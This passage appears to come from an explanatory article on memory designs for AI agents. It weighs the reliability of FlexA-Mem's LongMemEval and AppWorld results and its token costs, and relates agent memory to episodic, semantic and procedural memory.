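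The LongMemEval scores are less independent than the test on 147 tasks. Xu and colleagues chose settings on 60 questions and reported results on the other 440, but they had already looked at overall results for those 440 while designing the method for recovering pieces. FlexA-Mem only matched plain keyword search on LongMemEval, so the main conclusion about questions doesn't depend on the scores being independent. Most configurations ran once, and two runs of the same design on AppWorld differed by as much as 4.8 points. FlexA-Mem's lead over the next-best design on ordinary tasks at 4,000 tokens was 2.4 points, less than that difference. Its lead on the 417 harder tasks was 11.5 points, which is much less likely to be due to chance.

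Every history in these tests fitted into the model's context window, and reading the full history used fewer tokens in total than FlexA-Mem did. On LongMemEval, FlexA-Mem used about 177,000 tokens per question, including those used to write its records, compared with 105,000 for the full history. Its records could save tokens overall if an assistant answered many questions about the same history.

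### Two levels of detail about events

In Tulving's terms, the raw pieces resemble the details of an episodic memory. Each one preserves the exact words of a particular exchange or step and its place in the history. The timeline is shorter, but it also records particular events and when they happened, as in "steps 10–11: retrieved the passwords". Semantic memory would instead contain a fact like "Venmo commands need an access token".

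The reversal therefore concerns whether to store a few events in detail or many in outline. It doesn't show whether general facts are more useful than events, which was the choice in the Room. The timeline also largely serves as a working memory, because it keeps track of an unfinished task.

General knowledge could still be useful in AppWorld, since agents read the same documentation in task after task. García-Carrasco and colleagues tested a form of procedural memory there by having a language model turn records of successful runs into reusable workflows, which call a model only for the steps that need judgement. On three kinds of task, the workflows completed every new example at about a hundredth of the agent's cost per run, and the savings covered the cost of creating them after 31 to 50 uses.
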